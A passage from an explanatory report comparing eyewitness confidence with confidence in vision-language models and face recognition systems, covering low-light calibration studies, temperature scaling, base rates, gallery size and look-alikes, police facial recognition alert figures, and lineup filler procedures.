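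Researchers disagree about real witnesses because of the same choice of measure. In 2021, Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi reanalysed the Houston lineups, sorting cases by how many of seven viewing conditions, such as lighting and clarity of view, were poor. About 87% of confident picks were of the suspect when the view was good, compared with 71% when at least two conditions were poor. They concluded that a bad view makes even confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes reply that at Ayala's middle distances a similar share of confident picks, 73%, were of the suspect, yet suspect identification accuracy was 96%. Both can be right, because the first figure is the share of all picks that were of the suspect, while suspect identification accuracy is the share of suspect picks in which the suspect was guilty.

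### The 63% at 20 metres

Lockamyeir and colleagues got a worse result in 2020, even with the fillers left out. They assigned 3,762 people to simulated distances of 3, 10 or 20 metres. At 3 metres, about 97% of high-confidence suspect picks were right. At 20 metres, $d'$ was 0.29, close to chance, and just 19 of the 1,194 participants confidently picked a suspect. Wixted and Mickes estimated from the published tables and graphs that 63% of those picks were right.

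The dispute is over how much can be concluded from 19 picks. Wixted and Mickes argue that careful participants hardly ever claim to be sure after such a poor view, so the few confident picks may come largely from people who weren't taking the task seriously. They also note that real witnesses, unlike the participants, can decline to try. They consider the main finding to be how rare confident picks became, as the theory predicts.

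The evidence for confident mistakes rests on more than these 19 suspects, however. An accuracy of 63% means about 12 were guilty and 7 were innocent. Wixted and Mickes again estimated the number of innocent suspects as a sixth of the wrong picks from culprit-absent lineups, so about 42 people confidently picked someone from such a lineup. If half the group saw one, about 7% of that half made a confident mistake. Careless participants could account for that many errors, but only if there were dozens of them.

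Wixted and Mickes accept that people are not perfect at adjusting and that accuracy may break down as $d'$ approaches zero. Moore and colleagues object that one cannot tell from the theory at what value of $d'$ this happens. They argue that if memory is often that weak in real cases, a rule that works only for stronger memories is of little use to a court.

Studies of exposure time have also produced mixed results. In an experiment by Palmer and colleagues, people who saw a person for 5 seconds made fewer correct identifications than those who had 90 seconds, but highly confident witnesses were very accurate in both groups. In a virtual reality experiment by Moore and colleagues, high-confidence picks of a suspect, most of them made by children, were right about 52% of the time after 6 seconds of exposure and 58% after 34 seconds.

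Moore and colleagues had planned to collect 30 to 40 high-confidence picks in each group, but gave up when they saw it would take many years. If the theory is right, this problem is unavoidable, because worse views lead to fewer confident picks to check.

### Two small models in the dark

Lowering confidence when the view is poor should be easier for a model than for an eyewitness. The witness has to remember how poor the view was during the crime, whereas the model still has the image, in which darkness and blur can be measured.

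Ferdous tested this in July 2026 with Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two open models with about two billion parameters each. The models saw 100 photographs of food and chose the name of each dish from four options. Ferdous then damaged the photographs in six ways, each at three strengths, to imitate a phone camera's faults: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting and loss of resolution.

Five of the six did little harm. Qwen2-VL-2B stayed at least 87% accurate, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. Low light was different. At the severest setting, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give. Its average stated confidence fell by 0.029, to 87%. Its internal confidence fell by 0.057. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence hardly moved either. (SmolVLM usually ignored the request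 to state a number.)

Witnesses 210 feet away made less than a tenth as many confident picks as those 10 feet away, but Qwen2-VL-2B gave nearly the same confidence score for photographs it could not recognise as for those it could.

Ferdous emphasises that internal confidence was good at finding errors in milder conditions, with an AUROC of 0.92 on undamaged photographs. But there was only one error in those 100 photographs, so the AUROC shows only that this wrong answer had lower confidence than most of the right ones. Severe low light produced 78 errors, enough for a more meaningful test, and the AUROC there was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.75, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance.

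### Why temperature scaling made it worse

Temperature scaling is a common repair for miscalibrated models. It divides a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before converting them into probabilities. For a single confidence figure $c$, it works on the odds:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}$$

A temperature above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it away. Developers choose the value that gives the best calibration on a set of test images, then apply it to every image.

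Ferdous chose the temperature using undamaged photographs. The model was slightly underconfident on these, with confidence of about 90% and accuracy of 99%, so the best temperature was 0.5, which squares the odds. A confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. This reduced the ECE on undamaged photographs from 0.090 to 0.002.

In severe low light, the same correction raises the model's confidence from 87% to about 98%, while accuracy remains 22%. The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.650 to 0.756. The correction was fitted to good photographs, on which the model was underconfident, so it also raises confidence in low light, where the model is already overconfident.

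A different temperature would not have solved this. No positive value can move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so none could bring 87% down to 22%. A higher temperature would have reduced the overconfidence in the dark but worsened the calibration on good photographs. The underlying problem is that confidence was nearly constant, as it was for System A in the ten-answer table.

### A larger model that held back

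Ferdous's companion study, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, comes closest to finding the witnesses' pattern in a model. It applied the same kinds of damage to 100 food photographs and compared the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. Both were compressed to 4-bit precision, which stores a model's numbers more coarsely to save memory. For each model, Ferdous set an internal-confidence threshold that let it answer 90% of the undamaged photographs, then kept that threshold for the damaged ones.

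| Model | Photographs | Share answered | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, compressed | undamaged | 90% | 98% |
| 2 billion, compressed | severe low light | 48% | 88% |
| 2 billion, compressed | severe glare | 65% | 82% |
| 7 billion, compressed | undamaged | 90% | 100% |
| 7 billion, compressed | severe low light | 39% | 100% |
| 7 billion, compressed | severe glare | 44% | 100% |

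Without the threshold, the larger model would have been right on 80 of the 100 photographs in severe low light. The threshold withheld all 20 wrong answers and 41 right ones, leaving 39 answers, all of them right. Confident answers became rarer but stayed right, and every wrong answer counts as an error here, so the model did better than the witnesses at 210 feet. But with only 39 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

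The larger model's stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from errors, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56 in every low-light condition, where 0.5 is chance. In the 2-billion-parameter model, compression lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but reduced the AUROC of internal confidence from 0.95 to 0.80.

At the same damage setting, the uncompressed 2-billion model scored 60% in severe low light in this study but 22% in the first. Neither paper explains the difference, which is a reason to be careful with both. A change in the prompt or in how Ferdous marked the replies might account for it, but until the cause is known, the size of the drop in the first study is uncertain.

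Both studies also tested only small models, using food photographs with artificial damage and about 100 items per condition. The models had to choose among four options, so they could not decline to answer. The task was to recognise a type of dish, and picking out a particular person or bottle may be harder in bad light.

### Larger and newer models

Refusals matter because they were one of the few encouraging signs in earlier work. *Know What You do not Know* tested three older commercial models (GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) on images with noise, blur and compression. Higher refusal rates improved the models' calibration.

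Some 2026 models often refuse to answer when the photograph is poor. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to answer 51% of the questions with poor photographs, such as blurred or badly lit ones, and 1% of those where both the photograph and the question were clear. Gemma 4 12B refused 71% and 3%, but InternVL3.5-8B refused only 8% and 1%. The photographs were not artificially damaged, which makes the result more relevant to an agent with a camera.

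A model can refuse poor photographs as a group without its uncertainty showing which answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested the link between uncertainty and error by damaging computer-generated scenes, or the questions about them, and checking whether a model's uncertainty rose more when its answer changed from right to wrong. It did, but only slightly, with a median AUROC of 0.60 across models, methods and types of damage. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a median of 0.66, which fell to 0.50 once the researchers removed answers that an output limit had cut short.

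Refusals also depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers told four of the models to answer briefly, refusals on the same poor photographs fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. A developer who asks an agent for short answers to save time could unintentionally make it less cautious.

Other tests suggest that models seldom express uncertainty. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to yes-or-no questions about which objects were in a picture. Models rarely chose it, even when the researchers had removed the picture. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), four models labelled 32% of their wrong answers "high" confidence when the text, images and sound were corrupted together, up from 17% without the corruption.

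Longer reasoning may not help a model recognise when it can't answer a question. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, showed models a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, then replaced some or all of them with unrelated material. When they replaced all three, people judged about 98% of the questions unanswerable. Gemini 2.0 recognised that a question was unanswerable in 81% of cases when it answered directly, but in only 51% when it reasoned step by step first. The test used contradictory evidence, so the result may not apply to a dark or distant view.

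### Where the confidence comes from

A model can stay confident when the view is poor if its confidence never depended much on the image. *Look Before You Commit* (2026) tested for this in multimodal diffusion models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. Before each word, the researchers ran the model a second time with its access to the image blocked. Nearly 90% of the high-confidence word choices were just as probable without the image. Many words in an answer are predictable from grammar alone, so this doesn't mean that 90% of answers are independent of the image.

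Models can respond to image quality, though. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models an image and a passage of text that supported different answers. As the researchers blurred the image, the models' preference moved gradually towards the text. A simple formula predicted most of this shift:

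$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the text's answer over the image's. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, each expressed as a log likelihood ratio, as in the witness theory. The $\beta$ weights show how heavily the model counts each source, and $\pi_0$ is its preference before it processes either. Blur weakens $e_V$, so the text has relatively more influence.

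This could explain how an agent stays confident when its view is poor. Suppose a message tells a delivery robot that the person at the door is the customer. In good light, the camera image could contradict the message. In the dark, the robot has less visual evidence, so the message it was supposed to check determines its answer, and it may be just as confident as before. Barua and colleagues did not test identification, so this is an inference from their formula.

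Du found a similar gap after adding noise to the part of an image that held the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, while internal confidence stayed nearly flat. Du proposes training the model on pairs of clean and noisy images. The model earns one reward for being more confident on the clean image than on the noisy one, and another for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The first reward teaches the model to react to noise in general, so a model could earn it by losing confidence on noisy images that it still reads correctly. Developers would need to check that confidence falls most on the images the model misreads.

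### What would show that a model adjusts

To match the witnesses' pattern, a model would have to give far fewer answers above a fixed confidence level as the view gets steadily worse on the same identification task. The accuracy of those answers would also have to stay nearly the same, with every wrong choice counted. A lower average confidence on bad images would not be enough, since a model could produce it by subtracting ten points from every answer. Researchers should set the confidence level on clear images and keep it fixed, as Ferdous did, because the quality of the next image will be unknown when an agent is in use.

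A test also has to damage the image enough to make the model fail. Five of Ferdous's six kinds of damage barely lowered accuracy, so it was appropriate for confidence to stay steady. The most informative test uses an image with nothing useful left in it, where confident answers should almost disappear.

For systems that compare faces or objects by a similarity score, a more direct check is whether the same score produces less confidence when the image is dark or distant than when it is clear. It should, because witnesses appear to demand a stronger match after a poor view.

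Any of these tests would need far more than 100 images per condition. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of confident answers are wrong, researchers would need about 300 confident answers, all correct. If a model became as cautious as the witnesses at 210 feet and answered confidently on 3% of images, they would need about 10,000 images at that level of damage alone.

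## What happens when the target is absent and there are many candidates?

In laboratory studies, about half of the lineups usually include the culprit, and confident picks of the suspect are nearly always right. If the culprit were rarely present, equally confident picks could be wrong more often than right. A large gallery creates a separate problem, because the best wrong match resembles the target more closely as the search covers more faces or objects.

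### The same pick at different base rates

Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a suspect is guilty once a witness has picked them:

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{pick})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{pick})}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{P(\text{pick}\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{pick}\mid\text{innocent})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often witnesses pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, witnesses who saw all six faces together picked the culprit with high confidence in 414 of 1,390 lineups (29.8%). Wixted and Mickes estimate that they picked an innocent suspect with high confidence in 9 of the 1,383 lineups without the culprit (0.65%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 46.

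At a base rate of one half, a confident pick of the suspect raises the odds of guilt from 1:1 to 46:1, a probability of 98%. At a base rate of 1%, it raises the odds from 1:99 to only 46:99, a probability of 32%. About two out of three confident picks of a suspect would then be of an innocent person, even though the witnesses' memories were just as good.

The table shows the same calculation for each level of confidence. The counts come from Wixted and Mickes, but the ratios and percentages were calculated for this report.

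| Confidence | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 50% | 35% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 46 | 98% | 96% | 84% | 32% |
| 70–80 | 11 | 92% | 85% | 55% | 10% |
| 0–60 | 4 | 80% | 68% | 31% | 4% |

The 35% column matches the estimate for Houston, where the signal detection model implied that about two-thirds of police suspects were innocent. Wixted and Mickes know of no other estimate for a real police force. When they repeated their check on Ayala's data with the culprit in 35% of the lineups, the model estimated 32% for lineups shown all at once and 37% for those shown one face at a time. If Houston is typical, the base rate in ordinary police work makes little difference to confident picks but a considerable difference to hesitant ones.

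The 32% in the last column is a rough estimate. The nine innocent suspects are a sixth of 52 actual picks, and sampling error in those 52 alone could put the figure anywhere from about 27% to 39%. The calculation also assumes that witnesses would behave the same way if culprits were rare.

An agent cannot discard its filler picks, so it would do much worse at a low base rate, when the target is rarely present. If every wrong pick is counted, the confident witnesses' accuracy falls from 86% to 78% at a base rate of 35%, and to 7% at a base rate of 1%.

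Developers can correct an agent's confidence for a known change in base rate. Suppose they calibrate it on images half of which contain the target, then use it where only one image in 100 does. The correction is to divide the odds by 99, so a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%. This works only if the new images are otherwise like the calibration images.

### Cameras that look for rare people

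Almost no one who walks past a live face recognition camera is on the police watchlist. The British Transport Police tested such cameras at London railway stations for six months from February 2026. Their watchlist consisted mainly of people wanted by the police and courts. After each alert, an officer compared the image with the person and decided whether to speak to them.

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), official guidance for UK police, defines the false alert rate as false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the camera, and sets an expected rate of 0.1% or less. Suppose 100,000 people pass, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software identifies nine of those ten. A false alert rate of 0.1% would add about 100 false alerts. Only 8% of the alerts would then be right, even though the likelihood ratio is 900, about twenty times that of a confident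 witness.

Police report far lower rates than 0.1%:

| Deployment | Faces | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | about 2 | 173 |
| London railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | about 2 | none directly |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 6.5 | 122 |
| All of London's Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 3 | 962 |

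The most useful comparison is between the first two rows, which cover Croydon and the London stations. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the number of faces and arrests in Croydon, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* gives the single false alert. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports the figures for the stations. The two systems scanned roughly the same number of faces and produced the same number of false alerts. In Croydon, fewer than 1% of alerts were false if each arrest followed a correct alert. At the stations, the only alert by June was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

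The most likely reason is that few people on the watchlist walked through the stations while the cameras were there. The cameras could also have missed some who did. Police can find out only by putting their own staff on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras. The College of Policing says police should use this method to measure the share of listed people the software catches.

In the Western Australian trial, police calculated an error rate of 0.00065% by dividing nine incorrect alerts by 1.38 million faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputes this method, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives a total of 292 alerts, so about 3% of alerts were incorrect.

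The police figure, errors per face, is right for a passer-by who wants to know the chance of a false alert, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the error rate per alert, which is 3%. That is a good result, and police say none of the nine errors led to an arrest, though each led to an encounter with an officer. An agent that acts on its own alerts is in the officer's position, so its developers should report errors per alert as well as per face.

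The count of false alerts depends on someone checking the alerts. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) separates confirmed alerts from unconfirmed ones. On one day in December 2025, cameras in central Manchester scanned 40,766 faces and raised 15 alerts. Police recorded all 15 as true, but two were unconfirmed. If one of those two was wrong, 7% of the day's alerts were false, not zero.

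### Larger galleries contain better look-alikes

Suppose the chance that a photograph of the wrong person passes a similarity threshold is $f$. If a gallery holds $N$ photographs, none of them of the person sought, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With $f$ at one in a million, the strict limit in NIST's verification test, the chance that at least one wrong image passes is 0.05% for a gallery of 500 and 2.4% for one of 24,000. Michigan's police searched about 49 million images in the case of Robert Williams. At the same $f$, a search of that size would pass about 49 wrong images on average, and the chance of passing none is practically zero.

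The formula is too simple because it treats comparisons as independent and every wrong face as equally risky. The risk of a false match depends most on how many people in the gallery are from the same demographic group as the person sought. This could help explain why eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people, as the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports. If a watchlist contains many Black men, each Black man who walks past faces a larger pool of possible look-alikes. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. By a simple binomial test, though, eight out of ten is a significant excess unless at least about 44% of the people scanned were Black.

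Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested what happens when police put the top result of a face search into a lineup. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student studied a photograph of a "suspect", who played the culprit, then had to sort eight more photographs correctly by whether they showed the same man before going on. After a one-minute break, the student saw six photographs one at a time and said yes or no to each. Students saw all six even if they had already said yes, and could switch their choice to a later face. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

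Each student did this for six suspects. Some lineups contained the suspect. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the look-alike that a face recognition network found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs. The five fillers for each suspect stayed the same, and ranked 21st to 25th in similarity to him in the 5,000-image gallery.

| Sixth photograph | Lineups | Students picked him | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
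|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Students picked the look-alike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the one from either smaller gallery, and both differences were statistically significant. The pattern was the same when Argueta and colleagues left out lineups in which a student had changed their mind (18.3% for the largest gallery, compared with 6.7% and 7.7% for the others).

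The lineups were less fair with the largest gallery. With the 500-image gallery, students picked the look-alike only slightly more often than the average filler (8.2% against 6.4%), but with the largest gallery they picked it more than twice as often (20.2% against 8.5%). The simple Houston estimate relies on filler picks, so with the largest gallery it would have missed more than half of the mistaken picks of the look-alike. This makes the estimate unsafe whenever the suspect came from a face search.

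### How much of the effect is gallery size?

The study gives good reason to think that larger galleries produce more dangerous lineups, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Increasing the gallery from 500 to 5,000 photographs made almost no difference to how often students picked the look-alike, while a proportionally smaller increase, from 5,000 to 24,000, more than doubled the rate.

The network's similarity scores have the same odd pattern. The look-alikes' average similarity to the suspect was 0.18, 0.25 and 0.41 for the three galleries, so the smaller increase in gallery size produced the bigger jump in similarity. Vareto and colleagues had found that accuracy in putting the right person at the top of the ranking falls steadily with the logarithm of gallery size, so one would expect the larger increase to produce the bigger jump.

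One possible explanation is that the largest gallery came from a later release of the photograph collection, because the earlier one had too few suitable images. The researchers say the later release had been cleaned similarly. But if any photographs of a suspect remained under another name, the search would have returned the suspect as his own "look-alike". There is no evidence that this happened, and a gallery drawn from the same release would rule it out.

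The largest gallery also appeared only in the second of two phases, which used different students. For that phase, the researchers had to replace two of the original six suspects because photographs from the large gallery had already appeared in those two suspects' lineups. The 20.2% therefore comes from only six look-alikes, and one or two very close resemblances could account for much of it. The statistical tests treat the 622 lineups as independent, although they came from 104 students and eight suspects in all.

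Filler picks also rose with the largest gallery, from about a third of lineups to 42%. The rise could be chance, but a better look-alike should not make the same fillers more tempting, so perhaps the students in the second phase were more willing to pick someone. That would not explain the whole result, since the look-alike's share of all picks also rose, from 20% to 32%. Argueta and colleagues pooled the smaller galleries' results from both phases. Comparing galleries within the second phase alone would avoid differences between the phases.

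All eight suspects were African-American men, which kept the demographic group constant as the galleries grew. The researchers did not record the students' race, so they cannot say how much the difficulty of recognising faces of another race contributed. Students said they relied heavily on hairstyle, which a face recognition network is meant not to rely on. A witness may therefore find two people with the same haircut more alike than two people with similar scores.

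This casts little doubt on the basic mechanism. Pangelinan and colleagues had already found that as a gallery grows, the scores of the best wrong matches rise while the scores of correct matches stay nearly the same. Operational galleries are also hundreds or thousands of times larger than 24,000. But the experiment cannot provide a reliable estimate of how often a witness would pick the look-alike from an operational gallery.

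### Did the larger galleries make people more confident?

Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in their wrong picks, but their tests support this only in part. Among students who picked someone from a lineup without the suspect, average confidence was 5.80 with the 500-image gallery, 5.44 with the 5,000-image gallery and 6.18 with the largest. Confidence was significantly higher with the largest gallery than with the 5,000-image one ($p=0.012$), but the difference between the largest and smallest galleries was not significant ($p=0.205$).

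These averages also combine picks of the look-alike with picks of fillers, which made up about two-thirds of the picks from the largest gallery, so they cannot show whether students felt surer about the look-alike himself. That would require separate averages for the two kinds of pick, and even then the comparison would be weak because students picked the look-alike from the largest gallery only 21 times.

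Confidence was still somewhat informative. Students who picked someone when the suspect was present reported an average confidence of 7.46, significantly higher than with any of the look-alikes.

Students who picked nobody were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Those who wrongly rejected a lineup that contained the suspect had an average confidence of 6.81, and those who rightly rejected one without him averaged between 6.77 and 7.00. This fits the earlier evidence that confidence in a rejection predicts accuracy poorly.

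### Why a witness's agreement is not independent evidence

When a face search returns a suspect and a witness then picks that suspect from a lineup, the police seem to have two pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule allows them to multiply the two likelihood ratios only if the errors are independent. Here they are not, because the search has already removed the innocent people who look nothing like the culprit. The likelihood ratio for the witness has to take account of that:

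$$\frac{P(\text{pick}\mid\text{guilty and found by the search})}{P(\text{pick}\mid\text{innocent and found by the search})}$$

A better search for look-alikes raises the bottom of this fraction. In the Notre Dame study, students picked the real suspect in 54.9% of lineups, so a pick at any level of confidence had a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 with the 500-image gallery and 2.7 with the largest. Suppose there was a 10% chance of guilt before the lineup. The pick would raise it to 43% in the first case and only 23% in the second. (These are rough calculations from the study's percentages, since the lineups with the suspect and those with the largest gallery came from different phases.)

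In the extreme case, the look-alike resembles the culprit so closely that a witness cannot tell them apart. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and even an honest, certain witness adds no evidence to the search result. This is a strong argument for requiring other evidence before police put a search result into a lineup.

A larger gallery is more likely to contain the culprit, an advantage the study was not designed to measure. If enlarging the gallery raised the pre-lineup chance that the suspect is guilty from 10% to 30%, a pick with the weaker ratio of 2.7 would raise it further to 54%, compared with 43% for the small gallery. So a larger gallery makes the witness's agreement weaker evidence, but it does not always make identifications less accurate overall. Police who give that agreement as much weight as they would if ordinary detective work had produced the suspect will overestimate the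 case against that suspect.

The same reasoning should apply to an agent that searches for the closest match and then verifies it, although the Notre Dame study did not test one. For example, a hospital pharmacy robot might use a photograph to look for a package among 24,000 when that package is out of stock. Its encoder picks the most similar package, and a verification step compares the two images again with the same encoder. The second comparison uses the same information and gives the same high score, so it adds no evidence that the match is correct (its likelihood ratio is 1).

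A threshold that works well for a single comparison can also fail after a search. If only one wrong package in 1,000 would pass the verification threshold, about 24 of the 24,000 would pass. The search returns the best match, so verification would approve the wrong package after almost every failed search. Developers will miss this problem if they test verification on random pairs instead of the wrong matches that the search returns.

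Verifying with a second model may help, but only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. Two networks trained on similar images may both confuse packages with the same colours and layout. The package's barcode is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on colour or layout. For a person, the equivalent might be a record of where they were at the time.

The search results may also contain a clue that the target is absent. Argueta and colleagues cite work by Bhatta and colleagues (2025) on galleries that hold several photographs of the same person. If one photograph of someone ranks first but their others rank far down the list, the top match may be a chance resemblance, and the person sought may not be in the gallery. A robot could make a similar check if it had several photographs of each package, taken from different angles.

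## Which lineup procedures reduce misidentification, and why?

Police can prevent many mistaken identifications by warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent from the lineup, choosing fillers who fit the witness's description, and removing hints about who the suspect is. They also need to record the witness's confidence before anyone reacts to the choice. Most of these rules work by discouraging guesses or preventing other people's beliefs from being mistaken for the witness's memory, rather than by changing the memory itself.

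The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) explains that in 1978 the psychologist Gary Wells divided the influences on witnesses into two groups. Estimator variables, such as lighting, distance and the witness's stress, are part of the crime, and police can only estimate their effects afterwards. Police control the system variables, such as the choice of fillers. Kovera's *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023) describes an experiment in which 45% of participants judged a lineup correctly if the robber had been bareheaded and 27% if he had worn a hat. No lineup procedure can recover details that the hat hid from the witness, but a bad procedure can cause additional errors.

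In 2020 Wells, Kovera and four other researchers published nine recommendations for the American Psychology-Law Society. Four updated advice from 1998 on fillers, instructions, blind administration and confidence statements. The other five cover early interviews, evidence against the suspect, video recording, repeated tests and showups, in which police present one person alone. In studies that Kovera cites, covering nearly 17,000 real witnesses, almost 40% of those who picked someone picked a filler. Neil Brewer, another of the six researchers, expects significant improvements if police follow the recommendations, but an error rate that is still unacceptably high, according to *Questions loom over the future* (2020).

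### Before the lineup

Police should interview the witness as soon as possible and record the interview on video, according to Forensic Magazine's *Improving Eyewitness Identification Key to Protecting Innocent People*. Memory fades fastest at first, and a witness who later reads about the case can absorb details without noticing. An early description preserves what the witness remembered before much was forgotten or added. Police also need the description to choose fillers for the lineup.

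The second rule is to document evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup. This raises the share of suspects who are guilty. With witnesses as accurate as those in the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, a confident pick of the suspect is right 96% of the time if 35% of suspects are guilty, but 84% if 10% are. The National Academies cite a survey in which a significant fraction of US police agencies believed they needed no evidence, or little more than a hunch, to put someone in a lineup.

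In a 2023 report for Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit, Kovera found no specific evidence against Williams besides the face recognition match. A lineup was therefore a poor way to check the match, because it tested the same resemblance the search had relied on.

### How similar should the fillers be?

Uriah Courtney spent eight years in prison for a sexual assault before DNA evidence cleared him. Two witnesses had described the attacker as white, about 25 and brown-haired, with a goatee. Three of the five fillers in the lineup were clean-shaven, and Courtney's goatee stood out most. Anyone who had read the description could have narrowed the choice without having seen the attacker.

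Choosing fillers who all fit the description prevents this. Police can instead choose fillers who look like the suspect, but that can make a guilty suspect harder to recognise. In *Lineup fairness*, Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods by showing 1,965 people a video of a man stealing a handbag and, about three minutes later, a six-person lineup. The percentages below combine their counts from several lineups of each kind.

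| Result | Fillers matched to description | Fillers matched to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: witness picked him | 57% | 38% |
| Culprit present: witness picked a filler | 19% | 45% |
| Culprit absent: witness picked the innocent suspect | 21% | 16% |
| Culprit absent: witness picked a filler | 36% | 38% |

Matching fillers to the suspect slightly reduced misidentifications of innocent suspects, but it reduced correct identifications much more. Across all levels of confidence, witnesses were better at telling the culprit from innocent suspects when the fillers matched the description of the culprit.

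The experiment may exaggerate the difference. Research assistants searched police photograph databases for men who resembled the culprit, but the researchers took the closest matches for the innocent suspects from a set of only 49 faces. Suspect matching therefore raised similarity ratings much more when the culprit was present (from 2.20 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale) than when he was absent (from 2.07 to 2.48). An equally thorough search for fillers might have protected the innocent suspects better.

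Matching the description doesn't guarantee a fair lineup either. In one description-matched lineup, witnesses picked the innocent suspect 33% of the time, although that lineup had the best fairness score of the four without the culprit. Carlson and colleagues could not explain this result. The score came from people who chose the face that best fitted the description, so it could not measure resemblance to the culprit in features the description left out.

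This weakness matters most when the suspect was found through a face search, because that person will probably resemble the culprit in ways no witness mentioned. Kovera identifies this problem in Williams's lineup, where he was found through a face search but police chose the fillers another way.

Carlson and colleagues also tested extreme similarity, using computer-generated faces, and found that the lineups with the most similar faces produced the most mistakes and the fewest correct picks. One hundred students studied each face for one second, then saw six faces that were identical except for one, two or three features (the eyes, nose or mouth). When the target was absent, students picked someone from 72% of lineups in which one feature varied, 35% in which two varied and 19% in which all three did. When the target was present, they picked it from 65%, 76% and 73% of lineups, respectively.

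The diagnostic feature-detection hypothesis, which Wixted and Mickes proposed, explains why. Carlson and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model. Each of the culprit's three features produces a memory signal that averages 1, and each feature that differs from his produces one that averages 0. Someone with the culprit's eyes and nose but a different mouth therefore averages 2, compared with 3 for the culprit. How well a witness can tell them apart depends on that gap and on how much the totals vary:

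$$d_a=\frac{\mu_{\text{guilty}}-\mu_{\text{innocent}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{guilty}}+\sigma^2_{\text{innocent}})/2}}$$

With the model's variances of 4.5 and 4, $d_a$ is about 0.5 if only the mouth differs and about 1.5 if all three features differ. Shared features add random variation to both totals without helping to separate them, so a witness who ignored the eyes and nose and judged the mouth alone would raise $d_a$ from 0.5 to 0.9. Seeing the faces together helps a witness ignore shared features, because someone who sees six men with beards can tell that the beard is no use for choosing between them.

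Fillers can also protect an innocent suspect without improving the witness's judgement. A witness who guesses in a fair six-person lineup will pick the suspect one time in six, while a witness who says yes at a showup, where the suspect is presented alone, always picks the suspect. Researchers have therefore asked whether fillers help witnesses judge or only draw some of their guesses away from the suspect.

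Fillers can evidently improve witnesses' judgement as well as draw guesses away from the suspect. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Colloff and Wixted that separated the two effects. Participants saw the suspect's face next to others but had to judge only the suspect, so they could not pick a filler by guessing. They still did better than people who saw the suspect alone, and their confident identifications were more accurate.

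The best fillers may therefore match the witness's description but otherwise have little in common with the suspect. A 2021 study by Colloff and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, found that such fillers made lineups fair and improved witnesses' performance. Large photograph databases can lead police to choose fillers who look very much like the suspect, because they make such faces easy to find. *Towards Recommender Systems for Police Photo Lineup* (Peska and Trojanova, 2017) describes software that proposes fillers by their similarity to the suspect. Seven forensic technicians found many of the faces suitable, but no witnesses tried the lineups, so the test could not show whether the fillers were too similar.

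### Removing pressure and hints

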